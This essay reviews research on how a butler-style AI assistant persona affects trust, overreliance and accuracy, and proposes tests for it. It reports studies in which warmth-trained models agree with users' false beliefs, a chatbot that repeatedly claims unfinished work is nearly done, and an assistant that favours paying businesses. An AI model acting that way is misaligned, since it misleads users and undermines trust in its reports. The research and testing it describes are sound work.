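In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of the word "I" and a spoken voice on 2,165 American adults. Each person asked what looked like a language model 20 fixed questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. The researchers had written the answers in advance and varied only the opening, which was either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". About half the participants only read the answers, while the others also heard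 a synthetic female voice speak them.

The voice made the same answers seem more accurate. It also made the system seem more human, though by less than one point on a scale that went up to 25. It didn't change how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought a mistake would be, or whether they said they would check the answers elsewhere. Nobody had to check anything, so the last result shows only what people said they would do, not how much they actually relied on the answers.

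Something other than human-likeness may explain the effect on accuracy. People who heard the voice also read each answer, and repetition or closer attention might make a statement more convincing. A comparison with a deliberately mechanical voice would help separate these explanations.

In Cohn and colleagues' study, the word "I" had no effect on how human the system seemed. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. The abstract mentions only the medication result. Cohn and colleagues recommend that designers consider alternatives to "I", but opposite effects on two of five topics are weak evidence for changing how an assistant talks.

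The experiment also used "I" only once per answer, in an opening that never varied, and Cohn and colleagues suspect that people stopped reading it. Chatbots normally use the word much more often. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counted human-like behaviours in several chatbots and found first-person pronouns so much more often than other signs of personhood that it also presents the results without them. An assistant that frequently says "I think", "I noticed" and "I'd be careful" could affect people more than one that only opens with "Here's what I found", or people might stop noticing the word.

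Age affected the ratings somewhat but didn't change the effect of the voice. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), Americans aged 18 to 26 rated the system as less human-like and less accurate than older people did, and speech raised both ratings in every generation. The study used the same design as the 2024 experiment and the participants may overlap, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

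Nationality may matter more. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that human-like design makes people in different countries see AI as more human, but its effects on trust and engagement vary. A company that tests Perkins only in London therefore knows little about how users in Jakarta will respond to the voice.

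Accent is especially relevant to an imitation of JARVIS, who has a polished English voice. Cohn and colleagues cite an investment experiment in which people entrusted more money to a system with a standard southern British accent than to systems with Liverpool or Birmingham accents, but only when the system paid good returns. On that evidence, a voice like JARVIS's can increase trust in an assistant that performs well, but not in one that performs badly.

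All these experiments are short, whereas people may talk to the same assistant for years. Seymour and Van Kleek (2021), in *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants*, surveyed 500 users and found that those with closer relationships to their assistants also trusted them more and saw them as more human. Closeness may build trust, or people may grow close to assistants they already trust.

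### A voice that can sound unsure

A voice can also convey information that the words leave out. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) asked 98 students to identify ships and their headings through a simulated submarine periscope. An automated adviser called SAM suggested an answer each time and was wrong half the time. Students could accept its answer or enter their own.

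SAM appeared either as a humanoid robot or as a camera lens, and it spoke in one of three ways:

- In the first version, it spoke in a monotone.
- In the second, its voice rose and fell at random.
- In the third, its voice fell when it was right and rose, as if asking a question, on the part of the answer that was wrong.

The robot seemed more human than the lens, but there was no evidence that it affected trust, calibration or students' confidence in the advice they accepted. The voice with random inflections also seemed more human than the monotone voice, but it did not help. Only the third voice improved all three measures. This is one of the few results here about reliance itself, because the researchers measured how accurately students accepted and rejected SAM's advice.

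Older evidence suggests that human-like looks do little by themselves. Carter and colleagues cite a review of 25 studies in which the presence of a human-like face accounted for about 2% of the differences in trust and about 2% of those in behaviour such as task performance.

The researchers knew which of SAM's answers were wrong, so they could match the third voice's inflection to them perfectly. No real product has that information, and Perkins would have to estimate its own uncertainty. If it sounded hesitant about correct flight numbers and confident about invented ones, the voice would make calibration worse. Its maker should measure how often hesitation and error coincide before users hear any hesitation.

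Tone of voice is especially useful for showing how certain an assistant is, which makes the butler a poor model. His manner is supposed to stay the same whatever happens, and HAL's soft voice hardly changes while it is killing the crew. If an assistant reads out a verified appointment and a guess in the same calm tone, users can't tell from its voice which one is the guess.

### Trust after mistakes

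Human-likeness might also affect how quickly people lose trust in an assistant that starts making mistakes. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which people received gradually less reliable advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. Trust declined less when the adviser was more human-like, particularly when people were more uncertain. The differences between advisers largely disappeared when the advisers also tried to repair trust in a human-like way.

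De Visser and colleagues call this "trust resilience". It is good if the assistant has made one mistake in 50 and the user is about to give up on it. But the advisers in their study were getting steadily worse, and someone who goes on trusting an adviser like that is heading for overreliance.

*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, a later experiment, didn't find the same protection. In it, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, whose reliability fell in steps from 100% to zero. Trust declined differently across the four advisers, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. The task was new and the sample modest, so the original effect may still exist under some conditions, but it isn't dependable enough to design around, either as a benefit or as a danger.

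The finding about repair is more useful to Perkins's maker, because Perkins will eventually miss an urgent message and have to account for it. An apology such as "I'm so sorry, it won't happen again" may restore trust without making the next miss less likely. An explanation such as "I took the school's message for a newsletter" also admits the mistake, and it gives the user a reason to check the newsletters for other missed messages.

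### Female voices

UNESCO objects that female default voices build in subservience. Its concern is what such products may teach people about women, so the objection would stand even if a voice's gender had no effect on trust or reliance.

The two voice experiments above can't show whether a voice's gender matters, because Cohn and colleagues used only a female voice, Carter and colleagues used only a male one, and the studies differ in almost everything else. Older evidence suggests that people apply gender stereotypes to computers. Seymour and Van Kleek trace that evidence to the same Stanford research programme that produced the politeness experiment. Heyselaar's failed replication tested politeness to a computer with no voice, so it doesn't refute the gender findings, but it is a reason to test them again on current assistants.

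One response to the criticism has been to change the voice. Seymour and Van Kleek mention Q, a synthetic voice that its makers present as genderless. This may help with the stereotype about women, but the assistant's role remains subservient, as it would if a company replaced a female secretary with a male butler.

A proper test would use several voices of each gender reading the same words. With one actor and one actress, a difference in trust could come from any other difference between them, such as pitch, age or the breathiness that listeners heard in Sky. In the meantime, Perkins could ask each new user to choose a voice, with none preselected. That avoids a female default without assuming which voice people trust more.

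### When warmth makes the model less accurate

Cohn and colleagues kept the answers identical so that any difference in ratings had to come from the presentation. That was the right choice for their question, but it meant they could not test whether a persona makes the answers worse.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested exactly that. Their method had four steps:

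1. They collected 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each reply in a much warmer style while keeping the facts. The instructions, which the researchers published in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), asked for the tone of "someone's closest and most supportive friend".
3. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, including GPT-4o itself and models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba.
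4. They put the same questions to the original and warm versions of each model and compared the errors.

The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions did worse on all four:

| Questions | Rise in errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
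| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

On average, warmth training made a wrong answer 7.4 percentage points more likely. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, but the averages reach the bottom of that range only when the user's message contains something extra, such as a mention of being sad (11.9 points) or a wrong belief (about 11). When the user expressed admiration for the model, the increase shrank to 5.2 points.

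Someone asked one warm model whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat. In a single sentence, the reply expressed gladness that the person had "reached out" and falsely agreed that many products do. A worried vegetarian would have had little reason to doubt the friendliness or the claim.

### Ruling out other causes

Any training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the rise in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but the rise in errors was still 7.0 points after the researchers adjusted for length.

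In the most convincing check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, with direct and emotionally neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and they made fewer errors than the warm models in most comparisons. Training alone therefore can't explain the warm models' extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. For example, a cold rewrite removes reassurance, which is hard to give without agreeing with something.

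Perkins's maker probably won't train a model, because it is much easier to put "be warm and caring" into the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this with three models and found a similar but smaller and less consistent loss of accuracy.

It is still uncertain why warmth makes models less accurate. In the human writing that models learn from, kind people often soften the truth, so a model that learns kindness from it may also learn to soften the truth. Or the people who rate answers during training may prefer comforting ones. Either way, the loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might offer, though they haven't tested this.

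All five models date from 2024, and their makers have replaced them several times since. Newer models make fewer errors to begin with, and a large company may train for warmth and accuracy together, so the 7.4-point figure doesn't predict Perkins's accuracy. But the warm models scored almost the same as before on the standard tests, so a model could lose this much accuracy without its maker noticing from the usual results.

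### Adding the two effects together

A warm persona can make the user less careful and the model less accurate, and the two effects multiply. Suppose a neutral assistant gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and its user accepts 70% of the wrong ones, which leaves 7 errors. If a warmer tone only raises acceptance to 75%, the user ends up with 7.5 errors. If the tone also raises the number of wrong answers to 17, the user ends up with nearly 13.

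These figures are invented, except for the rise of 7 wrong answers, which is close to the average that Ibrahim and colleagues found. In this example, the change in the model does far more damage than the change in the user. An experiment with scripted answers, like Cohn's or Yazan's, would detect only the half point caused by the change in the user. Yazan's warm chatbot led people to agree with more wrong answers, but it could not give more of them because its answers were scripted.

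Kadambi and colleagues let the model write its own answers, so their experiment mixes the effect of a warm tone on users with its effect on the model. Some of the trust people placed in the warm versions may have been trust in worse answers. The simplest remedy is to run two tests, one with fixed answers to measure how tone affects users and one without users to measure how it affects the model.

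### Telling a model to be JARVIS

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish persona training, in which the model changes its manner but remains an AI assistant, from role-play, in which it takes on the identity of a particular person or character. They tested only persona training, so their results don't show what happens when a developer writes "You are JARVIS" in the system prompt.

Imitating a fictional AI may or may not make a model less accurate. JARVIS is dry and formal, closer to the cold style than the warm one, so imitating him might reduce accuracy only a little. But he also nearly always knows the answer, and a model that imitates him might guess where it would otherwise have answered "I don't know". A model playing Samantha would probably adopt her warmth, along with whatever loss of accuracy that brings.

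Perkins's maker can find out in an afternoon by putting the same few hundred questions to four versions of the assistant:

- a plain one
- a warm one
- one with instructions to be a polite English butler
- one with instructions to be JARVIS

The difference between the last two versions shows what the character adds to the manner, which no experiment on warmth can show. Some questions should have no answer in the user's mail, to see which version makes one up. Others should mention bad news, since sadness widened the gap most in the warm models.

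If the butler persona does turn out to guess more, the maker can still keep it. Perkins could copy flight numbers, dates and names directly from the original message and use the model only to write the sentences around them.

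## Testing whether the persona causes overreliance

Asking each version of Perkins a few hundred questions measures how often it is wrong, but not how often users would act on its mistakes. To measure that, the maker has to show people some mistakes and record what they do. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1990s, mostly with machines that had no persona. These experiments cover the last steps of the causal chain, in which trust leads to reliance and reliance leads to harm or benefit. The best recent experiment that starts with a persona cue used emojis and enthusiasm rather than a fictional character.

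### Following the machine against the gauges

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the classic experiment, in which 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, press a button whenever the plane passed a marker on the map, and respond when any gauge went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed instructions. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

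The aid made 12 mistakes in 100 events. Six times it gave no alert when something needed a response, and six times it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Researchers divide automation bias into omission errors, where people miss events the aid didn't flag, and commission errors, where people follow its wrong instructions.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
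| Events missed, out of the 6 with no alert | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | None to follow |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct overall, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Every student with the aid remembered afterwards that the gauges were accurate, but only one resisted all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. In a follow-up with 144 students, participants again followed more than half of the wrong instructions, and having a second person watch the same screen made no difference.

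The students with the aid still did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the events the aid got wrong. People can therefore rely too much on a machine and still be better off with it, which researchers would miss if they tested only planted mistakes.

On average, the students guessed that the aid had caught 81% of events, when it had caught 94%. Feeling relieved of responsibility seems to have mattered more than an inflated opinion of the aid, since students who felt that it had taken over the gauges and the map followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). The slogan "Consider it done" could easily encourage that feeling. But the students answered these questions after the session, so some may have been rationalising their behaviour.

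Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists the researchers' explanations: people take mental shortcuts, work less hard when they share a task, and defer to authority, including a computer they think is smarter than they are. A persona might strengthen some of these habits, because a butler character seems more like a colleague than a warning light does. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because its aid had no persona.

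*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, puts more weight on attention. Researchers had mostly treated complacency, the failure to monitor a machine, as a separate problem from automation bias, but the review combines the two in a single model. In this model, complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one. Skitka's students were in this position throughout, because they had to use the joystick continuously.

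If this is right, a user can miss an urgent message just because they are busy, even if they believe nothing false about Perkins. A participant with only one question to answer will probably check more than an office worker with 40 messages and a meeting in ten minutes, so a test of Perkins should keep participants busy.

### A test for Perkins

The maker could run the test in six steps:

1. Prepare about 20 summaries and draft replies in advance, and write each in the butler's manner and in a plain one. Ask someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test to confirm that both versions contain the same facts and sound equally certain.
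2. Plant mistakes at a known rate. Some should be wrong details, such as an invented flight number, and others should be urgent messages that the summary leaves out. Vary which tasks contain the mistakes, so that they don't always fall on the hardest ones.
3. Assign each participant to one persona at random. If people could choose, those who picked the butler might be more trusting to begin with.
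4. Let participants open the original messages, and log when they do. Give them a second job with a deadline, such as answering calls.
5. Count how often they accept right answers, how often they accept wrong ones, and how many urgent messages they miss.
6. Ask about trust at the end, because asking earlier might put participants on their guard.

Researchers have to compromise on how often the assistant makes mistakes. Perkins misses one urgent message in 50, and at that rate two thirds of participants would finish 20 tasks without encountering a mistake. Researchers therefore plant far more mistakes than a real product makes, which might make participants suspicious.

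The number of participants needed depends on how small an effect the maker wants to detect. If each person made one decision, about 120 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 40% to 58%. Detecting a rise from 75% to 80% would take about 1,100 per group. Having each person make several decisions reduces these numbers, but not proportionally, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

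Acceptance of right and wrong answers has to stay separate because the same rise in overall acceptance can have different causes. With invented figures, the butler might produce any of these results:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 80% | 40% | (for comparison) |
| Butler, outcome A | 89% | 57% | People agreed more with everything |
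| Butler, outcome B | 80% | 57% | People became worse at telling right from wrong |
| Butler, outcome C | 70% | 28% | People agreed less with everything |

In outcome A, the odds of acceptance (acceptances per rejection) doubled for both kinds of answer, from 4 to 8 for right answers and from 0.67 to 1.33 for wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 17 percentage points and acceptance of right ones by only 9, but this doesn't mean the butler is especially persuasive when it is wrong. Right answers had less room to rise because people already accepted most of them. The 17-point rise is what matters for harm, but the odds are a better guide to whether the butler has affected people's judgement or just made them more agreeable.

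### Why asking about trust is not enough

A questionnaire would be much cheaper, but people's answers can differ a great deal from their behaviour, even when the people are experts. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight in which the cockpit display gave pilots a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, and then wrote on a questionnaire that a warning on the display would not be enough by itself to diagnose a fire.

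In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found the same gap with chatbots. After students had learned that an assistant was wrong four times in a row, 61% still switched from their own answer to the assistant's on the next question. In a survey at the end, the same group rated their willingness to follow its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7.

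Trust can also change while reliance stays much the same, as it did after Chen's videos about machines, tools and companions. Even when users report their trust honestly and accurately, the score doesn't separate trust in correct answers from trust in wrong ones. If the butler raised average trust from 4 to 5, the maker couldn't tell whether users had become more willing to accept correct flight numbers, invented ones or both.

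The questionnaire can still help explain the behaviour once someone has measured it. If people accept more of the butler's wrong answers and also rate it as more able, the maker should look at how competent the persona is made to seem. If they rate it as kinder but no more able, the tone is a likelier cause.

### A warm chatbot with planted mistakes

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues comes close to this protocol. Each of the 199 participants saw three right answers and three wrong ones. The researchers generated neutral answers with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then had the model rewrite them warmly, keeping the facts the same. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants saw each answer for at least ten seconds before they could move on. They could question the chatbot, search the web or use another AI tool, and a browser extension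 logged the pages they opened.

For agreement with wrong answers, the coefficient of the warm style was 0.72 (p = .030), which is a difference in the logarithm of the odds. To turn it into something easier to picture, take a user who accepts 40% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers:

- The warm style multiplies the odds of acceptance by e^0.72, or about 2.05.
- An acceptance rate of 40% means odds of 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67.
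- Multiplying 0.67 by 2.05 gives new odds of about 1.37.
- Odds of 1.37 mean an acceptance rate of 1.37 / 2.37, or about 58%.

The starting rate of 40% is only an example, though it is near the roughly 35% that the statistical model implies for a typical participant with the neutral chatbot. The estimated odds ratio is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 3.9, so a user who starts at 40% might accept anywhere from 42% to 72% of wrong answers.

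The calculation also describes one user. The average over many users would rise less, because some people accept almost everything and others almost nothing, and a friendlier tone hardly changes either group. With as much variation between people as this experiment found, average acceptance would rise from 40% to roughly 53%.

### Overreliance or just more agreement

Yazan and colleagues conclude in their abstract that warmth increases agreement when the chatbot is incorrect. Their other results make this less clear:

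| Outcome | Coefficient for the warm style | p |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the chatbot was wrong | 0.72 | .030 |
| Agreement when it was right | 0.66 | .057 |
| Agreement with all answers | 0.47 | .077 |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | .347 |

The coefficients for wrong and right answers differ by only 0.06, and each has a standard error of more than 0.3. One p-value falls just below .05 and the other just above it, but that is little evidence that the effects differ. The warm style may have made people agree more with everything, as in outcome A. That would still be overreliance when the answer is wrong, but people would also be making better use of the chatbot when the answer is right.

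People agreed with more wrong answers without clearly getting more questions wrong. This can happen because each question had four options, three of them wrong. Someone who would have picked another wrong animal gets the same score after switching to the chatbot's answer, elephants. The accuracy result is also imprecise enough to be compatible with a moderate fall, so it doesn't show that the warm style was harmless.

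The statistical model makes the effect harder to judge because it adjusts for participants' trust in chatbots and for how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot, both of which they reported after seeing its answers. If the warm style made them more trusting, the adjustment removes part of the effect that the experiment was meant to find. The researchers assigned the styles at random, so comparing how often each group accepted wrong answers, without these adjustments, would avoid this problem.

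The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished the survey in under five minutes. These people may have been clicking through for the money, but they may also have been the most overreliant users in the sample. If more of them had the warm chatbot, excluding them would hide some of its effect. A maker who wants to remove careless participants should use a check unrelated to the assistant, such as an instruction to choose a particular option.

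Participants rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 out of 7 and the warm one's at 5.66, so the comparison was between a fairly friendly chatbot and a very friendly one. A reserved English butler persona might be no warmer than the neutral version.

The experiment is reasonable evidence that a more enthusiastic style makes people agree with a chatbot more, but weak evidence that the style makes them worse at noticing mistakes.

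### Whether users learn from repeated mistakes

One objection to worrying about this is that users will soon learn how good an assistant is, so a misleading persona would do harm for a few days at most. Jones and colleagues tested how well people learn this, but they did not vary the assistant's persona, so their results concern only how experience changes reliance.

In their first three experiments, students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer each time. In the first four conversations, it argued only for correct answers ("helpful"), only for wrong ones ("unhelpful") or for two of each ("mixed"). In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Some students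 found out the correct answer after each conversation and others did not.

The table shows how many students switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Fifth question | Students learned the correct answers | After a helpful assistant | After a mixed one | After an unhelpful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
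| One they had right and were sure about (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| One they had right and were sure about (experiment 3) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Students learned to tell a helpful assistant from an unhelpful one only when they received feedback. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

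In the fifth conversation of that experiment, the assistant was always wrong, and 67% of these students gave up a correct answer in which their average confidence had been 95%. The assistant had been right in the previous four conversations, so they had reasonably learned to trust it. Perkins could have the same effect without any persona, because users who have seen it flag 49 messages correctly may overlook a mistake on the 50th.

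Students without feedback could partly tell when the assistant was wrong. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. They often resisted a false claim but didn't become more sceptical of the assistant. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the assistant is unreliable.

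The fourth experiment, with 386 people recruited online, compared GPT-5 with human advisers. In the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human. So people seem to start with high reliance on AI and lose it when they see evidence of mistakes. A persona could therefore raise initial reliance only a little. It might have more effect on how quickly people lose confidence afterwards, but the experiments didn't test that.

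If participants already accept 90% of answers from the assistant without a persona, a butler persona that doubles the odds of acceptance would raise the rate only to about 95%, and a small test would probably miss the change. The maker should first try the tasks on a few people, without the persona, and keep those where acceptance is closer to 50%.

Flattery is the closest thing to a persona cue in these conversations. When the assistant flattered the participant in its opening message, the odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, adjusted for what the participant had written first. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, and a model may flatter people who already seem likely to agree.

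The researchers also told these assistants to persuade people of false claims, which is not how Perkins makes mistakes. Participants in the first three experiments earned nothing for being right, so people in a job with real consequences might be more careful and learn faster.

The most useful lesson for developers is that a test should give participants the same feedback as the real product. Users will discover an invented flight number at the airport, if not before, but they may never learn of a missed message, because the sender gives up or asks someone else. Telling participants after every task whether Perkins was right would make users look more adaptable than they will be at work. Withholding the answers also makes participants less likely to become suspicious when many mistakes are planted.

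In the third experiment, talking to the assistant changed 42% of students' final answers, while a line that only stated the answer changed 17%. A test with fixed texts could therefore understate the influence of a talkative butler like Perkins. But the test's main advantage is that both versions of Perkins say the same things, and free conversation would remove it. Testing fixed answers first and free conversation in a later round would show the persona's effect under both conditions.

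### When people reject right answers

A persona could also make people less likely to follow good advice. Someone who is reminded of HAL by a calm voice might ignore Perkins's correct warnings. Judging by Skitka's figures, a student who ignored the aid entirely would have done about as well as the students without one, giving up five correct responses in 100 to avoid the aid's mistakes.

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the clearest sign of underreliance was how hard participants thought a question was for the chatbot. For each standard deviation increase in this rating, their odds of accepting a right answer fell by nearly 80% and their odds of accepting a wrong one fell by about 85%, so this scepticism did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants gave the ratings after answering, though, so some may have rated a question as hard for the chatbot because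 they had already rejected its answer.

A test should record separately whether users check a reply and whether they reject it. Checking a correct reply takes perhaps 20 seconds, while rejecting it and writing another takes several minutes and may introduce a mistake.

Checking doesn't guarantee a better answer, either. The number of ordinary websites that Yazan's participants visited had no clear relationship with their accuracy, while those who opened more AI sources, such as another chatbot or an AI summary, tended to be more accurate. Yazan and colleagues suggest that many people treated a single website that agreed with the chatbot as enough proof. Participants chose their own sources, so the result doesn't show that a second chatbot is the better check. Given these findings, the maker should log both whether participants checked and what they decided afterwards.

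### Averages that describe hardly anyone

Of Yazan's 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 54 for some, and 63 for none, so an average rate of checking would describe relatively few of them. The warm style had no clear effect on whether people checked, and how much they already trusted chatbots mattered far more.

A persona probably has the most influence on people who decide case by case whether to check the assistant's work. If they are a minority, a small average effect could hide a large effect on them. To look for such an effect, the maker could measure how often people open the original messages in a practice round, before they meet either version of Perkins. Grouping participants by that habit and then assigning the personas at random within each group would keep habitual checkers from ending up mostly with one version. The maker should also ask about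 people's general trust in AI before the persona appears, because afterwards their answers may partly reflect it.

Some kinds of knowledge seem to help a little. Yazan's participants who knew terms such as "token" and "hallucination" were more often right when the chatbot was wrong, with odds about 50% higher for each standard deviation of knowledge. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more expert in physics or logic were no harder to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but only by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation. These results don't justify testing Perkins on its maker's own staff, who know where it goes wrong as well as what the terms mean.

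The way a test records behaviour can also affect who takes part. Most people who began Yazan's survey dropped out after learning they had to install a tracking extension. Those who stayed may care less about privacy, or trust technology more, than those who left. Logging clicks inside a practice inbox requires no extension, so fewer participants would probably drop out.

### Beyond a single session

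All the experiments above lasted a single session, but people may use Perkins every day for years. They might stop noticing the butler's manner within a week, or they might grow fond of him and check his answers less. It is hard to say which is more likely, because long studies of real use are scarce.

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, offer some clues. Between April and June 2025, they studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. People who felt that AI had made them more capable often used it almost as much after it made mistakes. A business owner, called Rhonda in the paper, asked a chatbot for an investor presentation, and it told her several times that the work was nearly finished. The chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting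 and she had to make the presentation herself, but she went on using chatbots.

A chatbot gave a medical student investment advice containing an invented figure, which he noticed only after a long exchange. He was frustrated, but later laughed it off and told the researchers that he had never trusted the chatbot. A questionnaire would have recorded him as a sceptic, even though he kept using the chatbot after it misled him.

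The researchers recruited only people who used chatbots every day, which excluded anyone who had given up after a bad mistake. Continued use also isn't the same as overreliance, because Rhonda may have carefully checked every later presentation. The study did not compare personas, but it does cast doubt on the idea that one embarrassing failure will correct the expectations a persona creates.

A field trial could test directly whether the persona causes overreliance. The maker would randomly assign new users to the butler or the plain version and, with their consent, follow them for 12 weeks. Planting mistakes in people's real mail would be indefensible, but it would also be unnecessary because Perkins will make enough mistakes on its own. If each user receives two urgent messages per working day and Perkins misses one in 50, each user would have about 2.4 misses during the trial, or about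 1,200 in a group of 500. An audit at the end could find the missed messages and measure how long each one sat unopened.

The maker would also need to confirm that both versions missed the same number of messages, since a persona can change the model's accuracy as well as the user's behaviour. People who stop using Perkins should stay in the count, or the butler could look safer just because the users whose messages it had missed had left. The most informative comparison would be between the first week and the last. If both groups open their inboxes equally often at the start, but the butler's users have mostly stopped doing so by week 12, a single laboratory session would not have detected the effect.

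## Checking loyalty and personal disclosure

JARVIS works for Tony Stark, and no company pays it for recommendations. A commercial assistant serves both its user and the company that runs it, and the two may want different things. Perkins has a butler's manners, but it lists restaurants that pay its maker ahead of others. A test that counts how many of the assistant's mistakes users accept won't detect this, because a restaurant that paid for its place may still exist, have a free table and serve a decent dinner.

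The butler's manners may also lead people to tell Perkins things they would tell a discreet servant. A reviewer therefore has to find out whose interests the assistant serves and what its persona encourages people to reveal. The experiments on these questions vary how a machine talks, how readily it agrees with people, or who they think is listening. They test how persona cues affect trust and behaviour, but none used a named fictional character.

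### Trusting the butler and trusting his maker

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, separate two kinds of trust. Competence trust is the belief that an assistant has the skills to do what it is supposed to do. Alignment trust is the belief that the assistant, or its developer, has the right motives and commitments towards the user. People can place either kind in the assistant or in the company behind it, so a user of Perkins might hold four separate beliefs:

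| | About Perkins | About its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Competence trust | "It can tell which messages are urgent." | "They know how to keep my mail safe from hackers." |
| Alignment trust | "It puts my interests first." | "They won't use my mail to make money out of me." |

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a user who thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit them, when it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. The software works as its developer intended, but the user has misjudged the developer. In their medical example, an assistant trained on data from a forum of amateurs gives persuasive but unsafe advice, which its developer never wanted. Better testing would help with the unsafe advice, but only a change in the developer's business would solve the problem of biased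 bookings.

A persona can encourage alignment trust in two ways. Human-like behaviour creates a sense of familiarity, which can affect even people who know they are talking to a machine. A role can also give people a reason to expect loyalty. Someone who gets medical advice from an assistant may expect a doctor's commitment to their health, although the professional duties that justify this expectation don't bind the software company. A butler persona combines a familiar manner with a role that suggests loyalty. However, this argument relies on research on other machines, and nobody has measured how much loyalty people infer from a butler persona.

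Some philosophers object that people can only rely on machines, not trust them, because a machine has no motives and so can't betray anyone. Gabriel and colleagues use "trust" more loosely but accept that the objection draws attention to the people who built the machine. That focus is useful for a reviewer because it is hard to investigate whether Perkins cares about a user, but the maker's accounts show what it earns when the user books a table.

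They also suggest that developers can reduce the need for trust by publishing claims precise enough for an outsider to disprove if they are false. "Payments never affect the order of restaurants" is precise enough, unlike "Perkins always has your best interests at heart". Failing to disprove the first claim wouldn't show that it is true, but an auditor would at least know what to look for.

### The AI loyalty proposal

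Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, propose holding assistants to a standard like the one for doctors and lawyers, who must put their clients' interests before their own. They call a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent, and prioritises the user's interests. A loyal assistant could even be more loyal than a lawyer, they argue, since it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. They list four criteria, which would ask roughly this of Perkins:

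| Criterion | What Perkins's maker would have to do |
|---|---|
| Value alignment | Stop taking money for recommendations, or show the payments prominently, and let users choose how to balance price, speed and privacy |
| Decision transparency | Explain why a restaurant came first, in terms the user can follow |
| Data integrity | Keep track of where data came from and who may legally receive it |
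| Personal privacy | Limit what Perkins keeps and shares, and warn users when an action puts their privacy at risk |

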